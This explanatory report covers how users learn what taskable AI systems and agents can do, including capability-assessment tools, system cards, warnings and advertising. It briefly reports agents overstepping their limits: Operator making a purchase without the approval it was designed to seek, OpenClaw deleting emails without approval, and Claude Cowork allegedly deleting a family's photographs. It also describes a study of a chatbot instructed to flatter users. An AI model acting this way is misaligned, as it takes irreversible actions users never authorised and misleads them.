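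### Drivers and "Autopilot"

Researchers have measured similar misunderstandings more carefully in cars. Many cars now have Level 2 automation, which both steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. People still misjudge it, even though it does only one job and so is much less taskable than Operator.

A system's name alone affects what users expect it to do. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, who heard the names of Level 2 driving systems but not the car brands or any description. Of those who heard "Autopilot", Tesla's name, 48% said it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For each of the other four names, the figure was 33% or less, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).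 Even for Autopilot, only 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap. The survey measured first impressions, and people who own cars with these systems may know better.

Drivers also have trouble telling what the system is doing at a given moment. The institute showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes, whose dashboard icons change when a feature stops working. Half of the volunteers first learned what the icons mean. Most of the others struggled to tell when the car had stopped steering. Many of the trained volunteers could tell, but often couldn't explain why it had stopped. Users who did not notice that Operator had frozen were similarly confused, but a driver who doesn't notice that the car has stopped steering may leave the lane.

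*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety experiment on whether the way a system is presented affects people who then use it themselves. In the experiment, 90 drivers were trained to use the same Level 2 system. Half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information.

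Nearly everyone understood that they had to keep paying attention. But the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident in the system, including in situations the materials did not cover, and more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. After all the participants drove on a freeway with the system for about 35 minutes, the differences between the groups often remained, and in some cases drivers became more confident that the system could handle situations it could not handle.

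During the drive, the system unexpectedly handed control back to the driver. Some drivers took five seconds or more to respond, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, and a car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds. Drivers who had learned from an in-person demonstration were the least likely to respond promptly, although they rated their training as more useful than drivers who had a printed guide or a video rated theirs.

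Experience can correct false expectations if it reveals the system's limits. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 study by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people each read an accurate, incomplete or wrong description of adaptive cruise control. They then used it on three simulated drives over six weeks, and their beliefs became more accurate. Those who had read an overstated description ended up trusting the system least, so exaggerating what a system can do may eventually lead people to use it too little.

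A later study on real roads was less encouraging. In 2015, Beggiato and colleagues trained 15 people and had each drive the same route ten times over two months. Participants tended to forget those of the system's limits that they had learned about in training but never met on the road. Someone who uses an agent only for small, routine jobs may likewise forget its limits, and then give it a larger job where they matter.

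## Can a separate tool work out what a system can do and tell the user?

A separate tool can already work out what programs can do in small simulated worlds and tell the user, but its developers have not yet shown that it helps people use a household robot or an email agent more safely. The idea is attractive because many people who lost files or money to an agent learned what it could do only after it had done it. A tool could first test the agent in a simulator, where deleting a file does no harm, and then describe the results to the user.

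Verma, Srivastava and colleagues at Arizona State University have been developing such tools since 2021. *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 dissertation from the university, lists what a tool should do. The tool should describe the AI system accurately, in language the user understands, and work for different types of system. It should also require little of the system it assesses, because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to support it.

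### What the tool needs and what it returns

*Asking the Right Questions* gives the example of a customer who isn't sure whether a grocery-delivery robot can do the job. She could ask a human courier whether they would carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag in summer, and she would worry if the answer was yes. The robot may have no way to answer, and she may not think of the question. The tool avoids both problems by choosing the tests itself, having the robot carry out a plan in a simulator, and recording what happens.

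The tool needs a simulator of the system's surroundings. Verma and colleagues think this is reasonable because developers already test robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs in simulators. A company can allow such tests without revealing its software.

It also needs the user's vocabulary, a list of terms such as "the door is open", with a rule for checking whether each term is true from the simulator's data. For toy blocks, the rule for "A is on B" might be that A is higher than B and has the same horizontal position.

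Finally, the system must be able to attempt instructions. It does not have to understand the user's vocabulary or explain itself.

The tool returns descriptions of the form "if X holds, the system can bring about Y", like the one for Link defeating Ganon in the Zelda-like game.

The tool runs its own tests because watching a system can be misleading. Someone who has only seen a robot fetch cups with the light on can't tell whether it needs the light. *Asking the Right Questions* compares its method with FAMA, an earlier program that learns from recordings instead of choosing tests. FAMA sometimes came close to the right description sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as it received more recordings, so it was hard to know when to stop adding them.

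### How the tool discovers that Link can defeat Ganon

The 2021 version started from a list of the system's actions. The version that Verma and colleagues published in 2022 starts without a list of capabilities, so it has to discover them. In the Zelda-like game, it gives the program that controls Link random tasks, each with a starting position and a position to reach, and records every position the program passes through.

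The tool then translates the recording into the user's terms. The simulator represents the game in pixels, but the user's vocabulary has only seven terms, such as whether Ganon is alive, whether Link has the key and whether a cell is empty. No term covers the direction Link faces, so when he turns on the spot, the translated state stays the same and the tool drops the repeated state. That leaves a series of changes that the user could describe.

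Each of these changes is a candidate capability. Suppose Ganon is alive in cell 5 with Link beside him in cell 6, and a moment later Ganon is gone and cell 5 is empty. The tool records what became true and what became false. It then replaces the specific cells with general labels so it can combine this case with similar ones elsewhere on the grid.

The first description is incomplete because Link may have been carrying the key when he defeated Ganon, and the recording doesn't show whether he needed it. Either he must have the key, he must not have it, or it makes no difference. The tool picks two of these possibilities and looks for a test that would turn out differently under each. For example, it can start Link next to Ganon without the key. If he defeats Ganon, he doesn't need the key, and the tool discards every description that requires it. It repeats this for the other terms, and for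 effects as well as conditions.

The program has never received an instruction such as "defeat Ganon", so the tool has to express each test as a pair of positions, for example one with Ganon and one without him, and check whether the program can get from the first to the second. It breaks longer tests into steps, as Verma and colleagues show in their slides. To find out whether Link can open the door without the key, the tool checks whether the program can get him to the door, and then from there to a position with the door open. If only the first step succeeds, the test shows that Link can reach the door but can't open it without the key.

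### Why the search does not take forever

Even a short vocabulary allows an enormous number of descriptions. Suppose there are 5 terms, which researchers call predicates, and 4 capabilities. In a capability's condition, each term can be positive (it must be true), negative (it must be false) or absent (it doesn't matter). In the effect, the term can become true, become false or stay as it was. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 slots to fill, with three options for each:

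3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible models

A computer that checked a million of these models every second would need about 385,000 years to check them all. Some of the models are redundant, because a capability that requires a term to be true does not also need to make it true. Ruling out such cases reduces the combinations for each pair of term and capability from 9 to 7, but that still leaves 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, models.

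The tool avoids this by settling one slot at a time. Each slot's three options make three possible pairs, so 40 slots require at most 120 comparisons. Rejecting an option eliminates every model that contains it, so settling the first slot rules out two thirds of all the models without listing them.

In practice, the 2021 version needed fewer tests than this calculation implies. It ran 48 tests for a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, with 9 terms and 4 actions, and 535 for the card game FreeCell, with 100 terms and 10 actions. The FreeCell tests took about 2.2 seconds each, or about 20 minutes in total. Each comparison also takes time because the tool must first use planning software to find a test that separates the two options, which can be slow when there are many terms.

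### What the guarantees require

Verma and colleagues prove that the descriptions from the 2022 version fit all the recorded behaviour, and that adding another condition or effect would contradict something that a system with the same recordings might do. With unlimited random recordings, the tool would find every capability that the user's vocabulary can express.

Another proof shows that the capabilities are "realizable", meaning that whenever the condition holds, some sequence of actions brings about the effect. This does not guarantee that the program will choose that sequence. The tests provide more direct evidence, since they show what the program did.

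These proofs assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result (determinism) and that nothing relevant is hidden (full observability). They also assume that the user's vocabulary is adequate to describe what the system can do, and that the system does not change during the assessment. After an update, someone has to repeat at least part of the work.

The least obvious assumption is local connectivity. If two situations look the same in the user's terms, the system must be able to get from either one to the other. The assumption holds for the direction Link faces, because he can always turn round. But suppose a household robot's user has no term for whether a cup is broken. A kitchen with a whole cup and one with a broken cup then look the same in the user's terms, but the robot can only turn the first into the second. The assumption therefore fails when a system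 can do irreversible damage that the user's vocabulary doesn't cover, which can include deleting files or sending emails.

### Four games and one user study

Verma and colleagues tried the 2022 version on four simple games, including the Zelda-like one. In another, the player cooks tuna pasta, and some ingredients may be behind a locked door. In the third, the player pushes blocks into holes to reach some cheese. In the last, the player builds a snowman from three pieces in the right order, carrying one piece at a time.

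The researchers used two kinds of program to play the games, one that followed rules they had written by hand and one that searched for a route to each goal. As expected, the tool needed more tests on larger grids. It also usually needed more tests for the rule-following programs, because many of the positions in its tests did not fit their rules, so those tests failed. But each test was quicker, since the searching programs had to search the whole game before giving up. None of the programs had learned to play, so the experiment did not include the kind of system that people find hardest to predict.

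In the user study, people who saw descriptions of capabilities did better than people who saw descriptions of keystrokes. The researchers recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, divided them equally between the two groups and excluded those who failed quality checks. Participants received no training beyond the rules of the game and the written descriptions. The differences in average time were statistically significant for all five questions, but the researchers reported no significance test for accuracy.

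The 43 people in the capability group also picked a short summary for each of the six descriptions from a list of eight. Everyone picked the correct summary for four of the descriptions, including "defeat Ganon". For "go next to door", 91% were right and the rest chose "go next to wall". For "pick key", 84% were right and the rest, about seven people, chose "break key". Confusing picking up with breaking makes no difference in a game, but a household robot's user needs to know whether it will pick up a vase or break it.

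The comparison with keystrokes may also make the tool look more useful than it is in practice. Few people who buy a robot receive a list of its motor commands. They have the manual, advice from friends and what they have seen the robot do. A tougher experiment would compare the tool's descriptions with those sources.

### When the same instruction has several outcomes

Real robots drop things, so determinism is a serious restriction. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, removed it. Their example is a café robot that can pick up an item if its arm is empty, its battery is charged and it is in the same place as the item. When it tries, there are three possible outcomes:

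| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot is holding the item | 0.7 |
| The battery is no longer charged | 0.2 |
| Nothing changes | 0.1 |

This version starts with a list of capability names, such as "pick-item", instead of discovering the capabilities itself, and works out what each one requires and does. A test is now a set of rules for the robot to follow, such as picking up an item if its arm is empty and then taking it to the dishwasher. The robot follows the rules several times (five in the experiments) because one attempt may not show everything that can happen. The tool first works out which outcomes are possible, settling one slot at a time as before. It then estimates the probability of each outcome by counting how often it occurred.

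The researchers measured accuracy by the average gap between the real and the learned probabilities:

δ = (1/|*D*|) Σ |*P*(*s*′|*s*, *c*) − *P*ₘ(*s*′|*s*, *c*)|

Here *D* is a set of test cases, each consisting of a situation *s*, a capability *c* and a resulting situation *s*′. *P* is the real probability of that result and *P*ₘ is the learned one. If the tool had estimated 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 for the café robot's three outcomes, the gaps would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and δ over those three cases would be about 0.03.

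They tested the tool on five simulated systems: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, an emergency robot and a lift controller. The final δ was close to zero for all five. They could compare the tool with GLIB, an earlier program that explores by setting itself distant goals, on four of the systems. The tool matched the best accuracy of one version of GLIB with at most 4% as many samples. GLIB was slightly better only on the warehouse robot, which has just two capabilities.

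Rare outcomes are still easy to miss. The tool would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000 attempts. A user may care more about a 1-in-1,000 chance that the robot starts a fire than about whether it picks up cups 70% or 72% of the time.

### Agents that run on language models

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to agents that run on language models. The tool discovers capabilities and handles outcomes that depend on chance. It separates what the user asked for from what happens, so a description can include side effects. In one example, a user tells a robot to clean a room. The robot has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. There is a 50% chance that the room ends up clean and the battery flat, a 25% chance that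 the room is clean and the robot is at its charger, and a 25% chance that the battery is flat and the room is still dirty.

The tool maintains two models of the agent, one pessimistic and one optimistic. Suppose a robot has fetched a cup with the light on and the door open, failed with the light off and the door open, and never tried with the door closed. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for the two situations that the tool has tested. The optimistic model extends each result to every situation that has not contradicted it, so it treats both success and failure as possible with the door closed. The two models disagree about the closed door, so the tool should test that next. Bramblett and colleagues prove that the description is correct once the models agree everywhere and the tool has seen every possible outcome, provided the vocabulary can express it.

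It may take a long series of instructions to reach a situation on which the models disagree. With 10 capabilities, there are 10²⁰ possible series of 20 instructions, far too many to try. The tool uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games such as Go. Each branch of the tree is a series of instructions, and the tool calculates what each model predicts at the end of it. A branch scores well if the predictions differ a lot. To decide which instruction *c* to explore next from situation *s*, the tool picks the one with the highest value of:

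*Q*(*s*, *c*) + κ √( ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *c*) )

*Q* is the estimated score of that instruction so far. *N*(*s*) counts the tool's visits to the situation, and *N*(*s*, *c*) counts how often it chose that instruction there. The second part of the sum is large for instructions that the tool has rarely tried, and the constant κ sets the weight of this part. After 1,000 rounds, the tool takes the best test it has found and runs it 25 times on the real agent. The search uses few resources because it runs only the two models, not the agent.

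One of the test agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to move around a small grid with locked doors, a key and patches of lava. Another, SayCan, was a simulated robot that moved blocks on a table, with a small Llama model from Meta choosing its actions. The tool found some odd limits:

| Agent | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent | Go to the north-west quarter | Succeeds 10% of the time, but picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
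| Grid agent | Get the blue key from the south-west quarter | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west, but fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time, and picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |

Few users would guess that an agent can fetch a key from across the grid but not from beside it. People who assume that AI struggles with the same things they do would expect the opposite. Both language models are now dated, and newer ones might not have these limits, but users would be no more likely to guess what limits the newer models have.

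Bramblett and colleagues compared their tool with one that learned in the same way but chose its tests at random. Their tool's average gap between predicted and observed probabilities was about 60% smaller for the grid agent and for an agent that plays a cooking game. For SayCan it was only 20% smaller, because the robot behaved so erratically that even well-chosen tests revealed little. In a blocks puzzle, random testing needed 19 times as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

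Before measuring accuracy, the researchers removed the rules under which an agent fails to do what the user asked, to focus on what the agents can achieve. The scores therefore don't show how well the tool describes the conditions for failure, which a user would also want to know.

The descriptions also generalise less well than those for Link. In the Zelda-like game, the tool could replace particular cells with general labels, because Link can defeat Ganon anywhere on the grid. Bramblett and colleagues tried the same with their agents and got poor results. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters but not from others with the same connections. A description of such an agent has to mention particular places and objects, so it will be longer and may be of little use in a different room.

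The form of the tool's description is another obstacle for lay users. The tool returns the pessimistic model, which is safer in unfamiliar situations but lists every tested situation in full. With only 20 true-or-false terms, there can be more than a million situations. The researchers wrote the short entries in the table above to summarize a few interesting results. They did not test whether users could understand the full descriptions.

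### Is there a simulator for an inbox or a home?

The tool for language-model agents needs a simulator that can return to any earlier situation, so it can test different instructions from the same point. This is easy in a game. For an email agent, someone could copy a mailbox and restore the copy after each test, but simulating the people who would reply to the emails is much harder. A home is harder still, because the simulator would have to include the user's furniture, pets and children.

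The simulator also has to resemble the real environment in the ways that matter, and people may not know beforehand what those are. Summer Yue's toy inbox was in effect a simulator, and it was probably too small to reveal that OpenClaw would delete emails without approval. A tool that ran thousands of tests on it would have missed the problem too. The tool would have needed an inbox of realistic size and a term for how much text the agent had already received, which few users would think to include.

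The researchers recognise this difficulty. *Asking the Right Questions* notes that errors in a simulator can make the results wrong, and Srivastava and Verma list the difference between computed behaviour and real outcomes among the gaps in current research. The 2023 paper also notes that users may not have access to a simulator at all. Verma and colleagues suggest that the tool could sometimes test the real system instead if safety is not at stake, but they leave the question of when this is safe to future work. The tests a user most needs, such as whether an agent will delete something it shouldn't, are the most dangerous to run for real.

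Cost and time may also be obstacles. Each test in the 2025 experiments involved 25 runs of up to 20 instructions, or as many as 500 attempts by the agent. If an attempt cost ten cents, a single test could cost $50. Most of the experiments had a time limit of two days, for worlds containing a few blocks or rooms. A manufacturer or an independent laboratory could pay for the tests once and share the results with every buyer, but the results might not apply to every buyer's system, because connected accounts and stored instructions differ between users.

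### Who supplies the vocabulary?

All the versions start with a vocabulary that somebody else has prepared. Srivastava and Verma suggest three sources. People in the same workplace, such as a factory, may already share a vocabulary. Users could learn a fixed set of terms. Software could also learn a user's concepts from examples, which is a separate field of research.

A factory is the most promising of these settings, because its staff already have agreed names for parts, places and tasks. Users of a household robot or a chatbot have no such agreed names, and many of the words they use are hard to turn into rules. Even the rule for "on" in the blocks example wrongly counts the top block of a tall tower as "on" the bottom one. Words such as "tidy", "urgent" and "polite" would be much harder to define. A language model could judge whether a room is tidy, but its mistakes would affect the description.

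A missing term can also make a predictable limit look like chance. Suppose a robot fails whenever its battery is low, but the vocabulary has no term for the battery. If the battery is low in a fifth of the tests, the description will give an 80% chance of success. The user could avoid every failure by looking at the battery light, but the description gives them no reason to check it. A similar gap may have affected the results for the grid agent, since its vocabulary recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent was in, not its exact position.

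The tool's description would omit any harm that its vocabulary didn't cover. Suppose the tool had tested Claude Cowork on the job in which it allegedly deleted the Davidov family's photographs. If the vocabulary had covered only whether the desktop was tidy, the tool could have reported a complete success. A user would have to think of the photographs before the test, and someone who had thought of them would probably have made a copy anyway. A vocabulary prepared by experts might help more, because experts know which kinds of damage users tend to overlook. They could include terms for permanent deletion, spending money and contacting other people in every assessment, whatever the user asked for.

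### Does it make anyone safer?

Verma wrote in 2024 that the purpose of this research is to let lay people understand the limits within which a system is safe. In these papers, only the study with the Zelda-like game tested the descriptions on people. Participants could use the descriptions to work out how Link gets from one position to another, but they didn't have to decide whether to trust the program with a task, and they lost nothing by being wrong.

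People who can understand a description may still use the system badly. They may not read it, or may forget it, as some drivers forgot the limits of cruise control. A description that is correct in the simulator but wrong at home might even make people overconfident.

The tools may be useful to the people who build AI systems sooner than to users, because builders have simulators and can cope with long technical descriptions. Bramblett and colleagues also mention this use. A designer who learned that an agent fails when it starts next to the key could fix the problem before any user encountered it.

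An experiment on safety would not be hard to design. Researchers could let people assign real tasks to an agent that would do some of them badly or dangerously. They could give half the people the tool's description and the other half the maker's ordinary instructions, then count how often each group assigned tasks the agent would do badly or dangerously and how often each group avoided tasks it would have done well.

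## Do labels, documents and menus tell users what a system can do?

Most people will never see test results for the exact system they use. They have only what its maker publishes, from one sentence under the chat box to a document of several hundred pages. This can help when it names the kinds of task a system fails at, but most of it is too general or written for other readers.

Capability disclosure is any information given to users about what a system can and cannot do. These are the main published forms:

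| Form | Main readers | Usual content |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developers who build on a model | Intended uses, test results, known limits |
| System card | Researchers, regulators, business customers | Safety tests and safeguards for a new model or product |
| Agent card | Researchers and policymakers | An agent's tools, autonomy, approval steps and safety tests |
| Instructions for use | Whoever operates the product | Purpose, operation, precautions |
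| Warning by the chat box | Every user | A sentence such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" |
| Example prompts and task menus | New users | Tasks the maker suggests |

Researchers have also designed labels for lay readers. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes AI Nutrition Facts, a label modelled on food labels that covers details such as the type of model, how long the service keeps data and whether people oversee it. A food label works because the product's contents are fixed, but what a taskable system does depends on the request. In interviews about prototype AI labels, reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), participants disagreed about whom the labels were for. Two doubted that performance figures reflect the experience of using a model.

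### Looking up a task in a system card

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.1 can find the unfair terms in a tenancy agreement. Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (1 September 2026) describes it as an advance in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Reading a contract is presumably knowledge work, so this is mildly encouraging. But the tenant can't tell from that description how often the model misses an unfair term, or whether it knows the law where they live. Even if the model scored highly on a test of legal questions, they would still have to guess at both.

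The card is more useful to someone whose task Anthropic blocks. It says that Fable has safeguards against certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a biology teacher could learn why the model refused a request.

Such a card is so long that finding anything in it takes patience. It runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The card for the previous version had 319, and the reviewer, who writes about these documents regularly, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. Shorter cards would suit lay readers better. *Impact Assessment Card* cites an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than a short one.

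Even users who read the documentation carefully can be misinformed if they read it before an error is corrected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "max effort". Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected the setting to "high effort".

The cards are mainly about safety, so it would be unfair to call them failures. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, has headings for forbidden content, users under 18 and mental health. A tenant with a contract would not look for those headings, though a regulator might.

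### What the makers of agents disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. More than half of those gaps concerned safety, testing and social impact, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23.

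Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies relied on documents about the underlying model, if they published anything. Users can't learn from a model's card what an agent will do with their files, because that also depends on the agent's tools, stored instructions and approval steps. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries. Manus, one of the two agents that confused people in Shome and colleagues' study, had information in one of the eight.

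Approval and stop controls probably matter more to a lay user than test results. The index records a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Staufer and colleagues found none for four others that can work on their own. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, while Perplexity's Comet browser worked on its own once given a task. That difference could help someone choose between them, whatever the task.

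The researchers read public documents and wrote to the companies, but did not test the agents. A company may have run tests it didn't publish, and a control it documents may not work. OpenAI designed Operator to ask before any purchase, but Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking.

### The empty text box

Few users open a system card, but they all see the text box. A washing machine's controls show what it can do, but a text box accepts any request without showing which ones the system can handle. Designers call this a problem of discovery, because users have to guess that a function exists before they can ask for it.

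Voice assistants had the same problem. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (2016), Luger and Sellen interviewed 14 users of assistants such as Siri and found that users' expectations differed greatly from what the assistants could do. For *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Ammari and colleagues analysed about 259,000 commands to Amazon Alexa and Google Home devices. People mostly played music, searched for information and controlled devices such as lights, although Amazon alone offered tens of thousands of additional functions. Some users may have wanted only music, but a log of commands can't show whether they did.

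An assistant of that period usually responded to an unsupported request with a message that it didn't understand, so the user at least learned that the function was missing. A modern chatbot attempts almost anything, so users can easily find out that it will write a contract, but they can't easily tell whether the contract is any good.

With agents, users are also unsure how much the system will do in response to a request, which made participants in Shome and colleagues' study hesitate to send one. Staufer and colleagues point out that people now use the same chat window to get answers and to have an agent act on websites, so they may not anticipate which requests will have consequences outside the chat.

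A menu can reduce this uncertainty by narrowing the choice. Businesses build their own agents in HubSpot's Breeze by filling in fields in a template, and the agents' actions require approval by default. This suits an office with a few recurring jobs, but a general assistant limited to such a menu would lose much of its value. Example prompts suggest a few things to type while still letting users type anything else. They show what the maker thinks is worth trying, but usually leave out the conditions and the risks. Anthropic suggests using Cowork to organise a desktop, and Davidov alleged that he lost 15 years of photographs on a job of that kind. The suggestion could include the risk in a few extra words, such as "Organise my desktop (can delete files permanently)".

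### Do warnings change what people do?

The most common disclosure tells users that the system can make mistakes, which most of them already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of those surveyed, 70% said that such systems make mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said that they never do.

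The respondents also marked phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. About four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". Some wanted to know how to check, and one asked which categories of answer are more reliable, which a general warning doesn't cover. But popularity is a poor guide to usefulness, since respondents also liked reading that AI is "constantly improving", which doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an answer.

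Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this standard warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. They followed the advice so rarely that a warning could hardly have lowered their reliance further. The result is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

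*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific warnings in a much larger experiment. The 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable, whatever the user had done. One group saw no label, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", which made no detectable difference. A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

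The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The estimated effects on people's belief that they were in the right were 0.08 and 0.09, but the margins of error reach about 0.2, so a small benefit remains possible. The experiment concerned flattery, and people may find factual errors easier to discount.

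Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result with a one-sentence disclaimer that asked people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had chosen to be often wrong, and could change their answers. Some participants saw the advice with the disclaimer, some saw the advice alone, and the rest tried other designs.

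The figures for the logic questions cover cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| | Plain advice | With disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer seems to have made participants more discerning, rather than just more suspicious. But it did not significantly improve the ratio for the beans, or the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. The researchers made many comparisons, and an improvement this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Participants also saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring one that appears under every answer.

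Some companies have dropped their warnings about medical advice. An *MIT Technology Review* article, *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT, who thinks removing the warnings increases use by making people worry less about false advice. The experiments suggest a general warning would not have protected users much.

### Stated accuracy and described limits

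People can take an accuracy figure as reassurance. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes a study in which stating any accuracy made people rely more on an AI system, even when the figure was 50% on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

Accuracy figures can still help when a system is worse than its users expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to identify the one person in each group of three who was telling the truth, with advice from an AI system that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time. People who relied on the worst system without knowing its accuracy did worse than they could have done alone, and telling them its accuracy removed this loss. The best system helped whether or not people knew how accurate it was.

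That experiment had one task, so one figure described the system well. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time on average may be right 99% of the time about grammar and 60% about local bus times. A user who relied on the average would be too cautious about grammar and too trusting about bus times.

Telling people where a system fails can help them use it more accurately. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested this with 225 people who spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds with the help of an AI system. Some were told about particular kinds of cases that the system handled badly. These descriptions improved overall accuracy for fake reviews and birds, but made no significant difference for satellite images.

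Only part of the improvement came from people correcting the failures they had been warned about, and that effect varied a lot. For reviews, Cabrera et al. think people knew the system was probably wrong but couldn't tell what the right answer was. The rest of the improvement came from people relying more on the system for cases without a description, which helped here because the system did well on those cases.

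### What advertising does to expectations

Users often see a product's advertising before they use the product. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested how long that first impression lasts by giving 162 people a language model to use and a web page that introduced it. The page gave the model's name and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they were using. Another third read about a worse model, and the rest read about a better one from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe they had GPT-5.

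Before using their model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read an understated one. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards the gap between the groups had narrowed but not closed, even though the design gave weaker models, on average, to the group that read inflated descriptions. If people had rated only what they experienced, the group that read understated descriptions should have given the higher ratings.

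The descriptions also affected how people worked. On the task with initials, participants whose model was oversold sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was about twice as close to the model's wording. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually had, and the description made no significant difference. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human judges, who agreed no better with each other.

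Inflated expectations don't always last. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 people expected supposed AI support to help them click on targets with a mouse, but afterwards they rated the mouse no easier to use with the support than without it. They could compare the two because clicking gives quick feedback and everyone tried the mouse both ways, whereas people buying a chatbot or an agent can rarely make such a comparison.

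A company can therefore gain a better reputation by overselling a model, at least for a while, without its customers getting better results. With a taskable system, a claim such as "our most intelligent model" raises expectations for every task, including untested ones. Drivers who learned about "AutonoDrive" were similarly confident in situations that their materials didn't cover. A claim about a named task gives buyers and regulators something to check. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer.

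### Instructions for use in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires instructions for use with every high-risk AI system, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety functions in machinery. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, how people should oversee the system and what maintenance it needs. Where appropriate, they must describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

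This is close to what a user needs, but few users of taskable systems will receive it. The Act addresses the instructions to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use a system for personal purposes. It also bases the requirements on a system's intended purpose, and a general assistant has no single one. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants may even take on the provider's legal duties. The Act does count advertising as evidence of intended purpose, so a company that promotes its assistant for hiring would struggle to argue that it never intended that use.

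An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, companies largely decide what most users can read about their systems.

### Can a finite list describe an open-ended system?

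No document can cover every task that people might give a taskable system, and neither can testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that seeing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

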